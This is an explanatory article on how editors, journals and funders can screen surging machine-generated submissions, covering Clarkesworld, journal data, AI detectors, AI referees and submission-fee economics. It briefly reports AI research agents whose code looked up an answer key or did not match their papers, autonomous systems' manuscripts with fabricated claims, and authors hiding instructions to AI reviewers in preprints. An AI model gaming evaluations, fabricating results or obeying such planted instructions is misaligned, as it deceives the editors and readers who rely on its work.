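# How editors, journals and funders can screen a flood of machine-generated submissions without inviting scams

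## Why has cheap machine text broken the old ways of screening?

Magazines, academic journals, conferences, research funders and preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before anyone has reviewed them) receive far more work than they can use, much of it from strangers. They are gatekeepers, people or organizations that choose among unsolicited submissions. Readers rely on these choices. A subscriber to a fiction magazine pays partly for the editor's taste, and a doctor who looks up a trial in a medical journal assumes that someone competent has checked it.

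Choosing among submissions takes the time of people who can judge them, and there are few such people. *More Versus Better*, by Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), describes the process at the management journal *Organization Science*, which they edit. A managing editor first checks each manuscript for plagiarism. A deputy editor then decides whether it deserves a closer look, and a senior editor who knows the specialty decides whether to send it to outside referees, who are volunteers. Rejecting a paper before the referees see it is called a desk rejection, and it takes the least time for everyone. Fiction magazines use fewer steps. First readers go through the unsolicited submissions, which the trade calls slush, and pass a small part of them to the editor.

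The labour of writing used to keep submissions few enough for the people screening them to read, although nobody had planned it that way. A short story took days to write and a research paper took months. Journal authors also had to wait for a decision, because a paper normally cannot go to a second journal while the first is considering it. An author who made a hopeless attempt at a famous journal could lose half a year. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (software that writes text on request), and writing came to require almost no labour. Journal authors still have to wait, but the delay matters much less when they can have another paper ready next week.

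### What the labour of writing did

In economics, screening means setting conditions that lead strong and weak submitters to behave differently, so that the gatekeeper can tell them apart. For example, a gatekeeper can require a costly signal, which is an action that shows quality because it is harder or more expensive for weak submitters than for strong ones.

Take a magazine that pays $600 for a story (the other numbers here are invented). A good writer has a one-in-ten chance of selling a story and values the labour of writing it at $40. A poor writer has a one-in-a-thousand chance and, finding the work harder, values it at $100. The good writer submits because the expected payment is $60, while the poor writer doesn't because the expected payment is only 60 cents. If a language model can produce a passable story for either writer for ten cents, the poor writer still expects only 60 cents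 but now makes an expected profit of 50 cents a story, so it makes sense to send hundreds.

Weak writers used to be kept out because writing took them more effort and they were less likely to make a sale. Even if the effort had been equal, their lower odds would have made them give up first. Language models remove the difference in effort but not the difference in odds. A gatekeeper can still use the odds to screen writers by requiring money or some other sacrifice with each submission, which is the idea behind submission fees, deposits and most of the other remedies now under discussion. The theory goes back to the economist Michael Spence in 1973. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) restates it as the claim that people with different hidden qualities can be told apart by a visible action when the net return to that action differs between them.

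### Clarkesworld

The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which Neil Clarke started in 2006, ran into the problem within three months of ChatGPT's release. In *A Concerning Trend*, a note on Clarke's post of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison thought the magazine's pay rate was an important detail. It pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, so a 5,000-word story earns the $600 in the example above.

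Clarke had been catching a small number of junk submissions since early in the pandemic. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) describes senders who wanted to be published without doing the work. At first they put their own names on other people's stories. Later they ran old stories through paraphrasing programs, and the clumsy results were easy to spot. According to figures that Fast Company Middle East took from Clarke's data, the magazine banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarism or machine-written stories before October 2022, then 50 in December and just under 120 in January 2023. By the middle of February, the bans had reached 38% of the month's submissions. On 20 February, more than 50 stories arrived before noon, and Clarke closed the magazine to new ones.

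Other editors told Clarke they had the same problem. It was worst at well-known magazines that paid well and never closed to submissions. Clarke attributed this to websites and channels that promote writing as a way to make quick money and steer people towards those magazines. *Asimov's*, an older magazine in the same field, was also affected. Its editor, Sheila Williams, reported in Locus' *Year-in-Review* (2024) that at least 294 of the 1,149 stories submitted in December 2023, about a quarter, were machine-generated.

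*Clarkesworld* reopened to submissions in March 2023, and the number of submissions kept growing. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the magazine received 14,805 stories in 2025, or 1,233 a month, about 130 a month more than the year before. The count excludes stories that led to bans but includes those Clarke suspected of machine help without being sure enough to ban anyone. These suspected stories also increased by roughly 130 a month, so they account for about all of the year's growth. None of them had a chance of reaching the second round of reading, which 179 stories (1.21%) reached.

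The magazine stays open to submissions because Clarke, who also writes its submission software, built an automatic check that moves doubtful stories into a separate queue. Only Clarke reads that queue, so the first readers can concentrate on the main pile. This has worked through surges that Clarke calls significantly worse than the one in 2023. The check does not save time overall, but shifts work to Clarke, who accepts the extra load so that unknown writers can still submit. In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that anyone can say how long this will keep working.

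### The flood at the journals

Academic journals have been flooded with submissions even though they pay authors nothing, which gives people after quick cash little reason to submit. The most detailed account comes from Gartenberg and colleagues, who used their own journal's records of all 6,957 first submissions to *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026, and 10,389 referees' reports. They counted 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. By comparison, the increase during the pandemic was 20%. They label the earlier period "before ChatGPT", although the chatbot had been out for a year by the end of it. If authors were already using it in 2023, the comparison understates the rise.

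To find out where the extra papers came from, Gartenberg and colleagues ran the abstracts through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote. They used the scores only in aggregate, since no such program is fully reliable on a single text. After ChatGPT's release, the number of papers scoring under 15% fell, while the number in every higher band rose by enough to offset that fall and account for the 42% growth. The heaviest users of AI were newcomers to the field and teams based outside English-speaking countries.

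Incentives at the authors' universities also seem to matter. Many business schools reward publication in a fixed list of journals that the University of Texas at Dallas has used since 2005 to rank schools. Schools do not publish their reward rules, so Gartenberg and colleagues inferred them from behaviour. They matched each of 48 schools whose output in the listed journals grew strongly after the ranking began with a school that had the same record before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT, submissions from the first group rose more, and the increase appeared in every band above 15%. Leaving out mainland China and Hong Kong gave similar results. The researchers concede that the measure is noisy.

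The extra papers mostly failed. Editors desk-rejected 70% of the papers scoring above 70%, compared with 44% of those scoring under 15%. They asked for a revised version, the usual route to publication, for 3.2% of the high-scoring papers and 11.9% of the low-scoring ones. Papers with light machine help, scoring between 15% and 30%, did about as well as papers with none. When papers by the same authors are compared, some heavy in machine text and some light, the effect of machine text on editors' decisions is no longer statistically significant. Too few authors may have submitted both kinds for a difference to show. But the result would also fit if using a model does little harm to a given researcher's paper and mainly adds submissions from people whose papers would have done badly anyway.

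One journal's experience might not be typical, so totals from larger bodies are useful. Achim collects figures from two of the largest publishers and from arXiv, the preprint server that physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) gives figures for ScholarOne, a submission system that Dahl manages and many journals share.

| Where | Periods compared | Growth in submissions | Source |
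|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 2024 to 2025 | about 20%, to over 4.2 million | Achim |
| Springer Nature | 2024 to 2025 | over 30%, to 3.1 million | Achim |
| arXiv | 2024 to 2025 | 14.3%, to 284,486 | Achim |
| ScholarOne, all journals | first quarter, 2025 to 2026 | 33% | Dahl |
| ScholarOne, journals with under 15 submissions a quarter | same | 81% | Dahl |
| ScholarOne, journals with over 1,500 | same | 20% | Dahl |

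ArXiv's total averages about 23,700 papers a month, up from about 20,700. For comparison, Achim cites an estimate that the number of scientific publications grew by 4 to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. The publishers' totals count submissions, so a paper that one journal rejects and another considers can appear in them twice. More rejection by itself therefore produces more submissions.

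The 81% growth at the smallest journals is the most striking figure here and the least reliable. A journal that goes from ten papers to eighteen has grown by 80%. Journals that fall in the smallest group because they had a thin year would tend to recover anyway. Dahl is cautious too, noting that the pattern fits both people with low-effort papers targeting the journals least able to screen them and ordinary growth in young fields. Dahl's figures on editors' decisions are harder to explain away. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections grew by 72% while decisions of all kinds grew by 43%, and desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49.

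Referees' reading time has not kept up with submissions. On one large submission system, Achim reports, referees accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled, so the number of referees who agreed to read something stayed roughly the same. An editor who once wrote to about five people to find two referees now writes to nine. A commenter under Dahl's post cited a smaller fall, almost a third, from an earlier industry report, so the direction is more certain than the size. Referees were already in short supply before language models added to the submissions. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

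### Why polish stopped helping

Editors might cope with more papers if they could still sort them quickly. The prose used to give them some help. Somebody who wrote a clear, well-organised introduction, cited the right work and used the field's vocabulary correctly had usually spent years in the field, and an editor with forty manuscripts to read could see this within a page or two. In 2002 the economist Glenn Ellison made a related distinction between the importance of a paper's contribution and the craftsmanship of its presentation. A language model can produce that craftsmanship with little effort from the author.

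In 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether the old clue still works. They followed researchers on three preprint servers, arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mostly for the social sciences), up to June 2024, and compared those who adopted language models with those who did not. Output rose by between 24% and 89% after adoption, depending on the field and the kind of researcher; Gartenberg and colleagues give a single figure of 36%. Researchers choose whether to adopt, and some adopters may have been about to publish more anyway, so adoption may not explain the whole rise.

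They also found that more sophisticated writing went with a better chance of later publication among manuscripts people wrote unaided, but a worse chance among those written with a model's help. An editor who still trusts elaborate prose would therefore favour the wrong papers in the second group, and editors usually cannot tell which group a paper belongs to.

This is broadly consistent with the finding at *Organization Science* if "sophisticated" means learned-sounding. Machine-written abstracts there were harder to read, with longer words, more jargon and more nouns made from verbs. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, described the effect in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) as a "sheen" over articles whose underlying argument falls short.

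Job applications offer a parallel. Writing a tailored letter used to take an evening, and applicants who suited the post had more reason to make the effort. By Achim's account, *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that generative AI made tailored applications a weaker signal and left employers less able to pick out the stronger workers. This hurt good applicants as well as employers, because those applicants lost a way to show their ability. The same should hold for an unknown researcher or a first-time author, who has little to show an editor except the text.

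Editors can still recognise weak work. The rejection rates at *Organization Science* suggest that they do so rather well, probably without knowing that a machine wrote it. But screening now takes more effort, because editors have to read for the argument where they could once judge by the style. Gartenberg and colleagues add that "the humans are getting tired."

An editor could respond by asking for more work, such as a second experiment, another dataset or a longer appendix. Achim's paper uses a mathematical model to study why that eventually fails. Each researcher knows the quality of their own work, $\theta$, and chooses a scope, $x$, which is roughly how ambitious the paper is. The editor sees $x$ but not $\theta$ and decides how deeply to review each paper. Weaker researchers need more effort to produce ambitious papers, so demanding scope keeps them from posing as stronger ones. As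 papers become easier to produce, the editor has to demand more scope to keep the two groups apart. But somebody must check everything the author adds, and Achim assumes that the reviewing time this takes grows without limit as scope does. Eventually, separating the groups would take more reviewing time than is available, and the editor has to start treating strong and weak authors alike. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about reviewing time. If software made checking easier at the same pace as writing, the point of failure would move further off, and Achim does find that better verification tools increase the amount of knowledge that review can establish.

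### How overload feeds itself

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, give a reason to think the problem will not resolve itself. Authors have a private sense of how good their work is, and they reveal part of it by where they submit. Someone with a modest paper who expects a careful reading at a leading journal sends it to a lesser one instead. Authors therefore do much of peer review's sorting themselves, as long as they expect the review to be accurate.

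An author submits when $pV > c$, where $p$ is the chance of acceptance, $V$ is what acceptance is worth to the author and $c$ is the cost of trying. Machine text lowers $c$, so more papers arrive. Referees who have more to read, or who are the editor's ninth choice, make more mistakes, which raise $p$ for weak papers and lower it for strong ones. More weak papers are then worth submitting, so the load grows and accuracy drops further. In the earlier example, if tired first readers let the poor writer's chance rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the expected reward for each story would rise from 60 cents to $6. In most markets a shortage of labour would push up wages and draw in more workers, which would stop the spiral, but journals mostly do not pay referees.

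It is hard to say how strong this loop is in practice, because the step from heavier load to worse judgement is doubtful. In 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, repeated an earlier test of how often separate groups of reviewers disagree about the same paper. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) notes that the rate of disagreement was the same as before, although the conference had five times as many submissions. This is evidence against any simple rule that more submissions make review worse. But a conference can recruit more reviewers as it grows, so the load on each of them may not have changed much.

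There is better evidence that reviewing has deteriorated since. More than 30% of the reviews at *Organization Science* now contain some machine writing, according to *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, a news report from WashU, where the journal's editor-in-chief teaches. Those reviews are harder to read than the others and focus on theory at the expense of data. Dahl describes how a reference invented by a model can get past both the author and a referee who is also relying on a model to keep up with work.

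### Who sends the extra work

The senders differ in what they want, and a measure that stops some of them will hardly touch others.

The people who first swamped *Clarkesworld* wanted money quickly and had no attachment to the magazine or to science fiction. Some of those whom Clarke banned for plagiarism wrote back to complain that they really needed the money. The arithmetic of the example explains their behavior almost entirely. Almost any cost per attempt turns a tiny expected profit into a loss. A ban is less effective against anyone willing to come back under a new name.

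Most of the growth at journals probably comes from honest researchers who now write more. Dahl argues that they don't think they are doing anything wrong. Buying a paper means finding a seller, paying and knowing that one has crossed a line, whereas someone who lets a model draft the text can reason that the research and ideas are still their own. Some of Dahl's readers disagreed, and one replied that a false reference cannot be accidental, because an author should have read every work on the list. Whatever their standards, these researchers have real names, employers and careers, and they respond to what their employers reward. Lamar Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief, told WashU that it is hard to blame junior scholars for choosing quantity over quality when universities promote them by counting publications. A small submission fee would not deter someone whose promotion depends on one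 more article, but a limit on submissions per person might, and so might a promotion committee that reads only a candidate's best few papers.

The distinction between these senders and the fortune-hunters is changing. The first waves Clarke received were wholly generated stories from outside the United States. By 2025 the suspicious stories were more often partly generated, and the United States had become their main source. Some of the senders are presumably people who already wrote stories and have begun using machine help. They are harder to detect and more awkward to ban.

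Before chatbots existed, businesses called paper mills were already selling fabricated or mass-produced papers, or places on their author lists, to researchers who needed publications. Language models have lowered the mills' production costs, as they have everyone's, but nobody has yet shown how much of the recent growth in submissions comes from mills. Mills are the hardest senders to deter with fees because they can add a journal's fee to the customer's bill, while a student or hospital doctor with an honest paper and no grant has nobody to pass it on to. A mill can also spread its papers over many customers' names, so a limit on submissions per author does little to stop it. To screen out mills, editors have to check whether the named authors exist and whether they did the work.

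## Can software do the screening?

If a program could screen submissions, editors would need no new rules about who may submit, and language models read as cheaply as they write. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a journal run by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human help) that produced 1,408 referee reports for $52.65, less than four cents each. An editor could use such a program to check whether a machine wrote a paper, whether the paper contains errors, or whether it is worth publishing. Programs are much better at the first two tasks than at the third.

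### Detecting machine text

The economists Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, the detector used at *Organization Science*, in a 2025 study that Gartenberg and colleagues cite. Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000 as machine-written (false positives) and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of texts from four models of that year (false negatives). Its makers report a slightly higher false positive rate, 1.6 per 1,000. Newer models have since replaced those four, and the makers keep updating the detector to match.

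Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, 700 written entirely by people and 300 written by a model. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 0.7 human-written papers on average and miss between one and eleven of the machine-written ones. At a rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag seven human-written papers. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many submissions are machine-written. If only ten of the 1,000 were, a detector with a 1% rate would flag about ten human-written papers along with the ten machine-written ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

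General-purpose chatbots are less dependable detectors. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues mixed 120 fake, machine-generated papers with real economics articles and asked four models to pick out the fakes. The models' success varied considerably. Fakes written by Claude, Anthropic's model, got the highest average quality ratings and were the hardest to spot.

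Even an accurate detector measures only who wrote the prose, not whether a model chose the question, wrote the code or ran the analysis. Partial use is also hard to classify. The editorial by Gartenberg and colleagues scored 8.8% on Pangram, probably because they had used a model for light copyediting. They call their cut-offs of 15%, 30% and 70% judgement calls.

High-scoring papers are rejected more often. *Organization Science* desk-rejected 70% of the papers in its highest-scoring band, against 44% in its lowest. A tired editor might well choose to reject high-scoring papers unread. For every 1,000 papers rejected this way, the journal's editors would avoid 1,000 first readings and lose 32 papers they would have asked authors to revise.

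But the score is weak direct evidence of quality. Editors reject nearly half of the papers with hardly any machine text, so a low score doesn't show that a paper is good. They reject heavily machine-written papers at a high rate, but Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, point out that this doesn't show that editors penalise polish, because those papers may also have less substance. The earlier comparison of papers by the same authors also suggests that the score partly picks out weaker authors. It will do this less well as stronger researchers use models for more of their drafting, and an automatic rule based on the score would then reject more good papers without anyone noticing.

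### Checking whether the work holds up

A program can check whether every reference exists, which is useful now that some gatekeepers ban authors who invent them. Programs can also find mistakes in the argument. According to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026), several of the five leading economics journals are trying Refine, a tool that searches papers for errors. Ben Golub, one of its creators, says it finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals have already read. Golub has an interest in promoting the tool, and the "problems" could range from a mislabelled column to a false theorem.

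The *Journal of Agent Research*, which has agents as editor and referees, gives a better idea of when such checking works. Ahmad and colleagues (2026) let 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, do research for twelve weeks and share it on a preprint server. One of the laboratories founded the journal in the last week. Referees who saw only the text objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

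If half the papers in a pile were flawed, an objection from referees like these would raise the chance that a given paper was flawed from 50% to 52%. Sixteen pairs is a small sample, so the true figure could be much better. Maier explains that the referees failed because they treated weaknesses disclosed in the corrected versions like hidden ones, so an author gained almost nothing by disclosing them.

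Checks that involved the code went better. During a pause in refereeing, the agent editor read the code behind three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found that the code in each did not match what the paper claimed. One program had looked up the answer key. A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. This showed the editor which criticisms overturned the main conclusion. About half of the major ones did (77 of 156), as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

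These studies were unusually easy to check because most of them trained or tested small language models, and the agents had deposited their code and data. A journal can require a deposit too, but a program can rerun little of an interview study or a mouse experiment, and analysis code will also run on invented data. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a study in which automated review passed ten of 37 manuscripts by autonomous systems. Human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

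### Judging merit

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise good papers. They took ten recent articles from each of 100 ranked economics journals, removed the names of authors and journals, and had the four models rate them. The ratings for both originality and rigour fell steadily from the top journals to the bottom ones.

Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, score papers from leading finance conferences, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. The journals published 18 of the 276 papers in the main analysis. A paper that the model scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be published, a rise of 2.9 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. The scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but those for originality and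 significance did not, even when the researchers had the model read a guide that tells referees to weigh importance.

The definitions of these four qualities came from Newton and Riddiough (2026). According to Lu and colleagues, Newton and Riddiough found that a model with a detailed scoring guide rates finance papers very reliably. Ratings can be reliable, meaning consistent, and still be wrong about a paper's importance.

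The results on originality are compatible if models can detect large differences between papers but not small ones. The economics articles came from journals ranging from famous to obscure, while a conference committee had already selected every finance paper. An editor facing a flood of submissions could use a model for a rough first sort, but would still have to choose among the decent papers, and editors say most of their decisions are of that kind.

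With only 18 publications, though, the finance study could easily have missed a modest effect. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and again found no statistically significant link for originality or significance. But the estimate for significance was now positive and more than half as large as the one for correctness, and the data don't clearly distinguish the two. Both models are old, and current ones may not have the same limit. The link with clarity may also weaken, because anyone can now buy clear prose very cheaply.

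The two teams also differ on whether models favour known names. Pataranutaporn and colleagues put different names and universities on the same 30 papers. Three of the four models gave higher ratings to well-known economists, and at least three favoured elite universities. Lu and colleagues left the names on their papers and found that the authors' standing did not explain why the model's scores predicted publication. But they were asking a different question, and 82% of their papers had an author who had already published in a top-three journal, so there were few unknown authors to mark down. The name-swapping experiment is the better evidence on bias, and it suggests an easy precaution of removing names before a model reads the paper.

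Authors' names sway human referees too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), who sent reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. When only the laureate's name was shown, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 65% when only the other name was shown.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest case for machine referees. They compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 draft papers with comments by carefully chosen experts, paid through a Harvard service. A model from another company rated the machine reviews higher on every measure, and former journal editors who judged a sample blind also favoured them. The machine reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the experts' comments. But the service tells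 its experts to help the author revise and not to dwell on whether a journal should accept the paper, so the comparison doesn't show that a model is better at judging what to publish.

### Whether to bar machine text

Many journal editors would let authors use models and reject bad work however it was written. Gartenberg and colleagues call bans unrealistic and harmful to research, and note that making authors disclose their use of AI does not reduce the number of papers. After a workshop with editors of social science journals, Munger similarly argues in *Peer Review 2027* that authors should be allowed to use models and that people should put more effort into evaluation. Editors can enforce a rule against plagiarism because the copied source is proof, but they can seldom prove that an author has broken a rule against AI, and each author gains by breaking it.

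Fiction magazines have a better reason for a ban, because a subscriber to *Clarkesworld* may be paying for a story that a person made up, whereas a doctor reading a trial wants the result to be true. In Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that readers may feel defrauded by machine-written fiction and that human authors suffer from the competition. But they doubt that any editor or program can keep telling human and machine writing apart. They expect magazines that want only human work to end up taking it from authors they already trust, which would shut out the unknown writers for whom Clarke keeps *Clarkesworld* open.

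That may be too pessimistic about stories written entirely by a model, if detectors can keep up with new models. Partly generated stories, now the more common kind among *Clarkesworld*'s suspicious submissions, are much harder to detect. A mistake also does more harm when the penalty is a ban. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a magazine that issued bans based on the detector alone would wrongly ban up to 15 of the people who submit 14,805 stories a year. Having a person check every flagged story, as with Clarke's separate queue, would spare most of them.

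Judging only the work avoids these accusations and is fairer to authors who need help with English, but somebody still has to read a bad paper to find out that it is bad.

### How far software stretches reading time

Some journals already use models to check papers. *Econometrica*, one of the leading economics journals, runs conditionally accepted papers through a tool that looks for technical and expository problems. A *Management Science* article, *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), proposes using models earlier, to give submissions a structured first review. Lu and colleagues would share the model's technical check but not its overall score, because the score mixes things the model assesses well with things it assesses badly. The journal would often have to run the check itself, since several publishers forbid referees to upload manuscripts to outside tools.

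Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, measures a journal's reviewing capacity in completed referee reports, and the effect of screening software can be estimated in the same unit. A journal that receives 1,000 papers, sends half to referees and gets two reports on each needs 1,000 reports. If submissions grow by 42%, as at *Organization Science*, and editors still send out half, it needs 1,420. If half of the extra papers contain serious errors and software catches every one, the journal still has 1,210 papers and needs 1,210 reports, 21% more than before the increase. Editors could desk-reject more of the remaining papers, but then they would run short of time themselves.

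The papers left over are what Bichler and Gopal call marginal, meaning correct but unimportant. In their model, picking out marginal papers becomes more valuable, relative to catching flawed ones, as the ratio of marginal to flawed submissions rises. That ratio may well be rising. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents in the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues did more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer new concepts. According to Maier, 20% of the agents' studies in continual learning, their largest topic, introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 90% of human studies. The comparison favors people, because major conferences had already selected the human papers. Still, many of the agents' studies would pass a validity check, and an expert would then have to decide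 whether anyone needs them.

Submitters will also adapt. Authors can run the same checks before they submit and fix whatever the program flags. This helps when they correct real errors, but not when they only learn how to pass the checks. Some have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their preprints. Faster decisions may also attract more submissions, which in Bichler and Gopal's model can use up part of the time saved.

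Deterring people from submitting is harder still. *Clarkesworld* has had worse surges since Clarke built an automatic check than it had before, even though detection can make submitting unprofitable. For the poor writer in the first section's example, a detector that missed 3.8% of generated stories would cut the expected payment from 60 cents to about two cents, which is less than a story costs to generate. Perhaps the senders don't know how poor their odds are, and they lose nothing when a story is rejected. They would notice a fee before they sent anything.

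## Does a submission fee keep out the right submissions?

Authors pay a submission fee to have their work considered, whether or not it is accepted. Someone who sends out hundreds of machine-written submissions would almost always pay the fee and be rejected, but an honest author with a risky paper has to pay it too. Whether a fee stops the mass submitter without stopping the honest author depends on what each expects to gain from submitting.

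### The author's decision

The rule given earlier, that an author submits when the expected reward exceeds the cost of trying, needs one more term:

$$pV > c + f$$

As before, $p$ is the chance of acceptance and $V$ is what acceptance is worth to the author. The cost of submitting is now the production cost $c$ plus the fee $f$. Submitting is worthwhile only if $pV$ is at least $c+f$, so the lowest chance worth taking is $(c+f)/V$.

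Suppose publication is worth $5,000 to an author. If a paper costs $500 to produce, the author needs at least a 10% chance of acceptance to break even. If a model cuts the cost to $5, a 0.1% chance is enough, and a $100 submission fee raises the minimum to 2.1%. A cost of $5 is realistic for a paper that only has to look plausible. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier estimates of $15 and $2.33.

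The fee therefore restores only part of the old barrier. Authors with a 2.1% to 10% chance of acceptance, whom the labour of writing used to put off, still find it worth submitting. A fee of $495, the amount the model saved them, would restore the 10% threshold. *Organization Science* invited revisions of 3.2% of its most heavily machine-written papers. Some of those will be rejected later, so the group's average chance of acceptance is lower, perhaps close to 2.1%. On these numbers, a $100 fee would put off some authors but not all.

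What an author gains from acceptance matters as much as the size of the fee. Azar estimated in *The Review Process in Economics* (2005) that an article in one of the top ten economics journals raised a professor's salary by about 3%, or roughly $37,000 over the rest of a career. An author with that much to gain would pay $100 for a 0.3% chance of acceptance. A writer whose short story would sell for $600 would need a chance of about 17% to justify the same fee, and the good writer in the earlier example has only 10%. A fiction magazine could screen with a much smaller fee. Even $1 is more than the 60 cents that the poor writer expects to earn from each story, and the good writer would hardly notice it.

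A fee also applies each time an author tries a new journal, whereas the author writes the paper only once. If an author puts $500 worth of effort into a paper and sends it to five journals in turn, that averages $100 an attempt, but the last four attempts take almost no extra effort. With a $100 fee at each journal, the author pays as much for the fifth attempt as for the first.

The fee has to be due whatever the decision. Many journals charge nothing to submit and collect an article processing charge (APC), which an author pays only if the journal accepts the paper. With an APC, the rule becomes $p(V-f) > c$. For the same $5,000 prize and $5 cost per paper, an APC of $2,000 raises the lowest chance of acceptance that makes submitting worthwhile from 0.1% to only 0.17%, because an author with poor odds will almost certainly not have to pay it.

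When an author submits for free, others pay for the decision. *Manuscript Submissions Are Up! That's Good, Right?* (2025), a post on the blog The Scholarly Kitchen, assumes that a journal spends $20 on a desk rejection and $100 on a rejection after review, and recovers the money from subscribers and the authors it publishes. Azar also counted the time of unpaid referees. Two referees at five hours each and an editor at one hour, all valued at $50 an hour, come to $550, and overheads bring the total to about $600. Both sets of figures are rough guesses, but they suggest that a $100 fee would cover the blog post's estimate for a desk rejection several times over and only a fraction of Azar's estimate for a full review.

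### Waiting as a price

Even journals without fees cost authors money, because authors have to wait for a decision. Azar's main argument is that the wait cost them far more than the fee did. An article in a top-ten journal added $2,700 a year to a salary of $90,000, so a four-month wait cost its author a third of that, or $900. The figure was $510 for an article that ended up in a second-tier journal and $210 for one in the third tier. Submission fees at the economics journals Azar looked at were no more than $175.

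Azar then calculated when an author who is sure of a place in a second-tier journal should try a top one first. With a $50 fee and a four-month wait, it is worth trying if the chance of acceptance is above 4.5%. The threshold falls to 2.3% if the journal decides in two months and rises to 7.1% if it takes six. Editors who speed up their decisions to please authors therefore attract weaker papers. In Azar's illustration, a typical top-five journal would receive about 630 extra submissions a year, doubling its load. Azar did not present that number as a forecast, and it depends on a guess about how many mediocre papers could be submitted, but the direction of the effect is more secure. Lawford (2026) notes in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that the economist Derek Leslie made a similar case for delays in the same year.

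Azar estimates that cutting the wait from four months to two would save an author between $255 and $450. A journal that made this cut could raise its fee by about that much and leave the author's decision whether to submit roughly unchanged, and the research would come out two months sooner. A companion paper, Azar's *The Academic Review Process*, lists higher fees among the ways to speed up review without inviting frivolous submissions. It also suggests making only the weaker papers wait.

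Waiting is harder on stronger papers, whereas a good screen should be harder on weaker ones. An author with a future top-ten article loses more than four times as much by waiting as an author with a third-tier one. The lost months are also pure waste, because nobody else gains them. A submission fee does go to someone, but that gives the gatekeeper a temptation that waiting does not.

Even so, there is a case for using both a fee and a delay. Cotton (2013), in *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, studied authors who differ in how easily they can pay and how easily they can wait, and found that a journal gets the best papers by combining a moderate fee with a moderate delay. One reason is that the combination turns away fewer good authors than relying on either alone. A fee high enough to do all the screening would exclude good authors with little money, and a delay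 long enough to do it would exclude those whose contracts are about to run out.

In an earlier working paper, *An Application Game with Fees and Time Costs*, Cotton found that using delays instead of higher fees helps authors with tenure, who can wait, but hurts those without it and lowers the journal's quality. When the same model is applied to permits, abolishing the fee helps poor applicants and hurts rich ones, while abolishing the red tape does the reverse.

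### Where the rejected papers go

An author whom one journal puts off usually has somewhere else to send the paper. Fourie builds this into a model of journals ranked from best to worst. Let $C$ be what the paper is worth to its author if it goes straight to the next journal down, $d$ the expected wait, $w$ the cost of waiting per month, and $\rho$ the rate at which the author discounts the future. The author tries the better journal when

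$$e^{-\rho d}\,[\,C + p(V-C)\,] - C - wd \ge f$$

The term in brackets is the payoff the author can expect once the decision arrives, which is $C$ for certain and, with probability $p$, a further $V-C$. The factor in front discounts this payoff because it comes later. The next term, $C$, is what the author could have had by going straight to the lesser journal.

For example, suppose acceptance is worth $5,000 to an author at the better journal and $3,000 at the next, the chance of acceptance at the better one is 20%, and a four-month wait costs $50 a month. Ignoring interest, trying the better journal first has an expected gain of $400 and a waiting cost of $200, so the author will pay a fee of up to $200. If the fee is $250, the author will go straight to the lesser journal. The simpler rule ignores both the wait and the lesser journal. Under that rule, if the paper were already written,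 the same author would pay up to $1,000, five times as much.

The equation also suggests that waiting has become a weaker screen. For a sender with many machine-written papers that no journal is likely to want, $C$ is close to zero, and $w$ may be too. If both are zero, the left-hand side is positive however long the wait, so the sender always submits when there is no fee. Waiting is a much greater burden on people with decent alternatives.

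Fourie uses the model to ask what fee a journal needs. Referees can write only so many reports, so something has to put authors off until the demand for reports fits the supply. Waiting puts off some of them, and the fee has to put off only the rest. If authors' beliefs about their chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the required fee, as a share of the prize $V-C$ discounted for the wait, is

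$$1 - z - h$$

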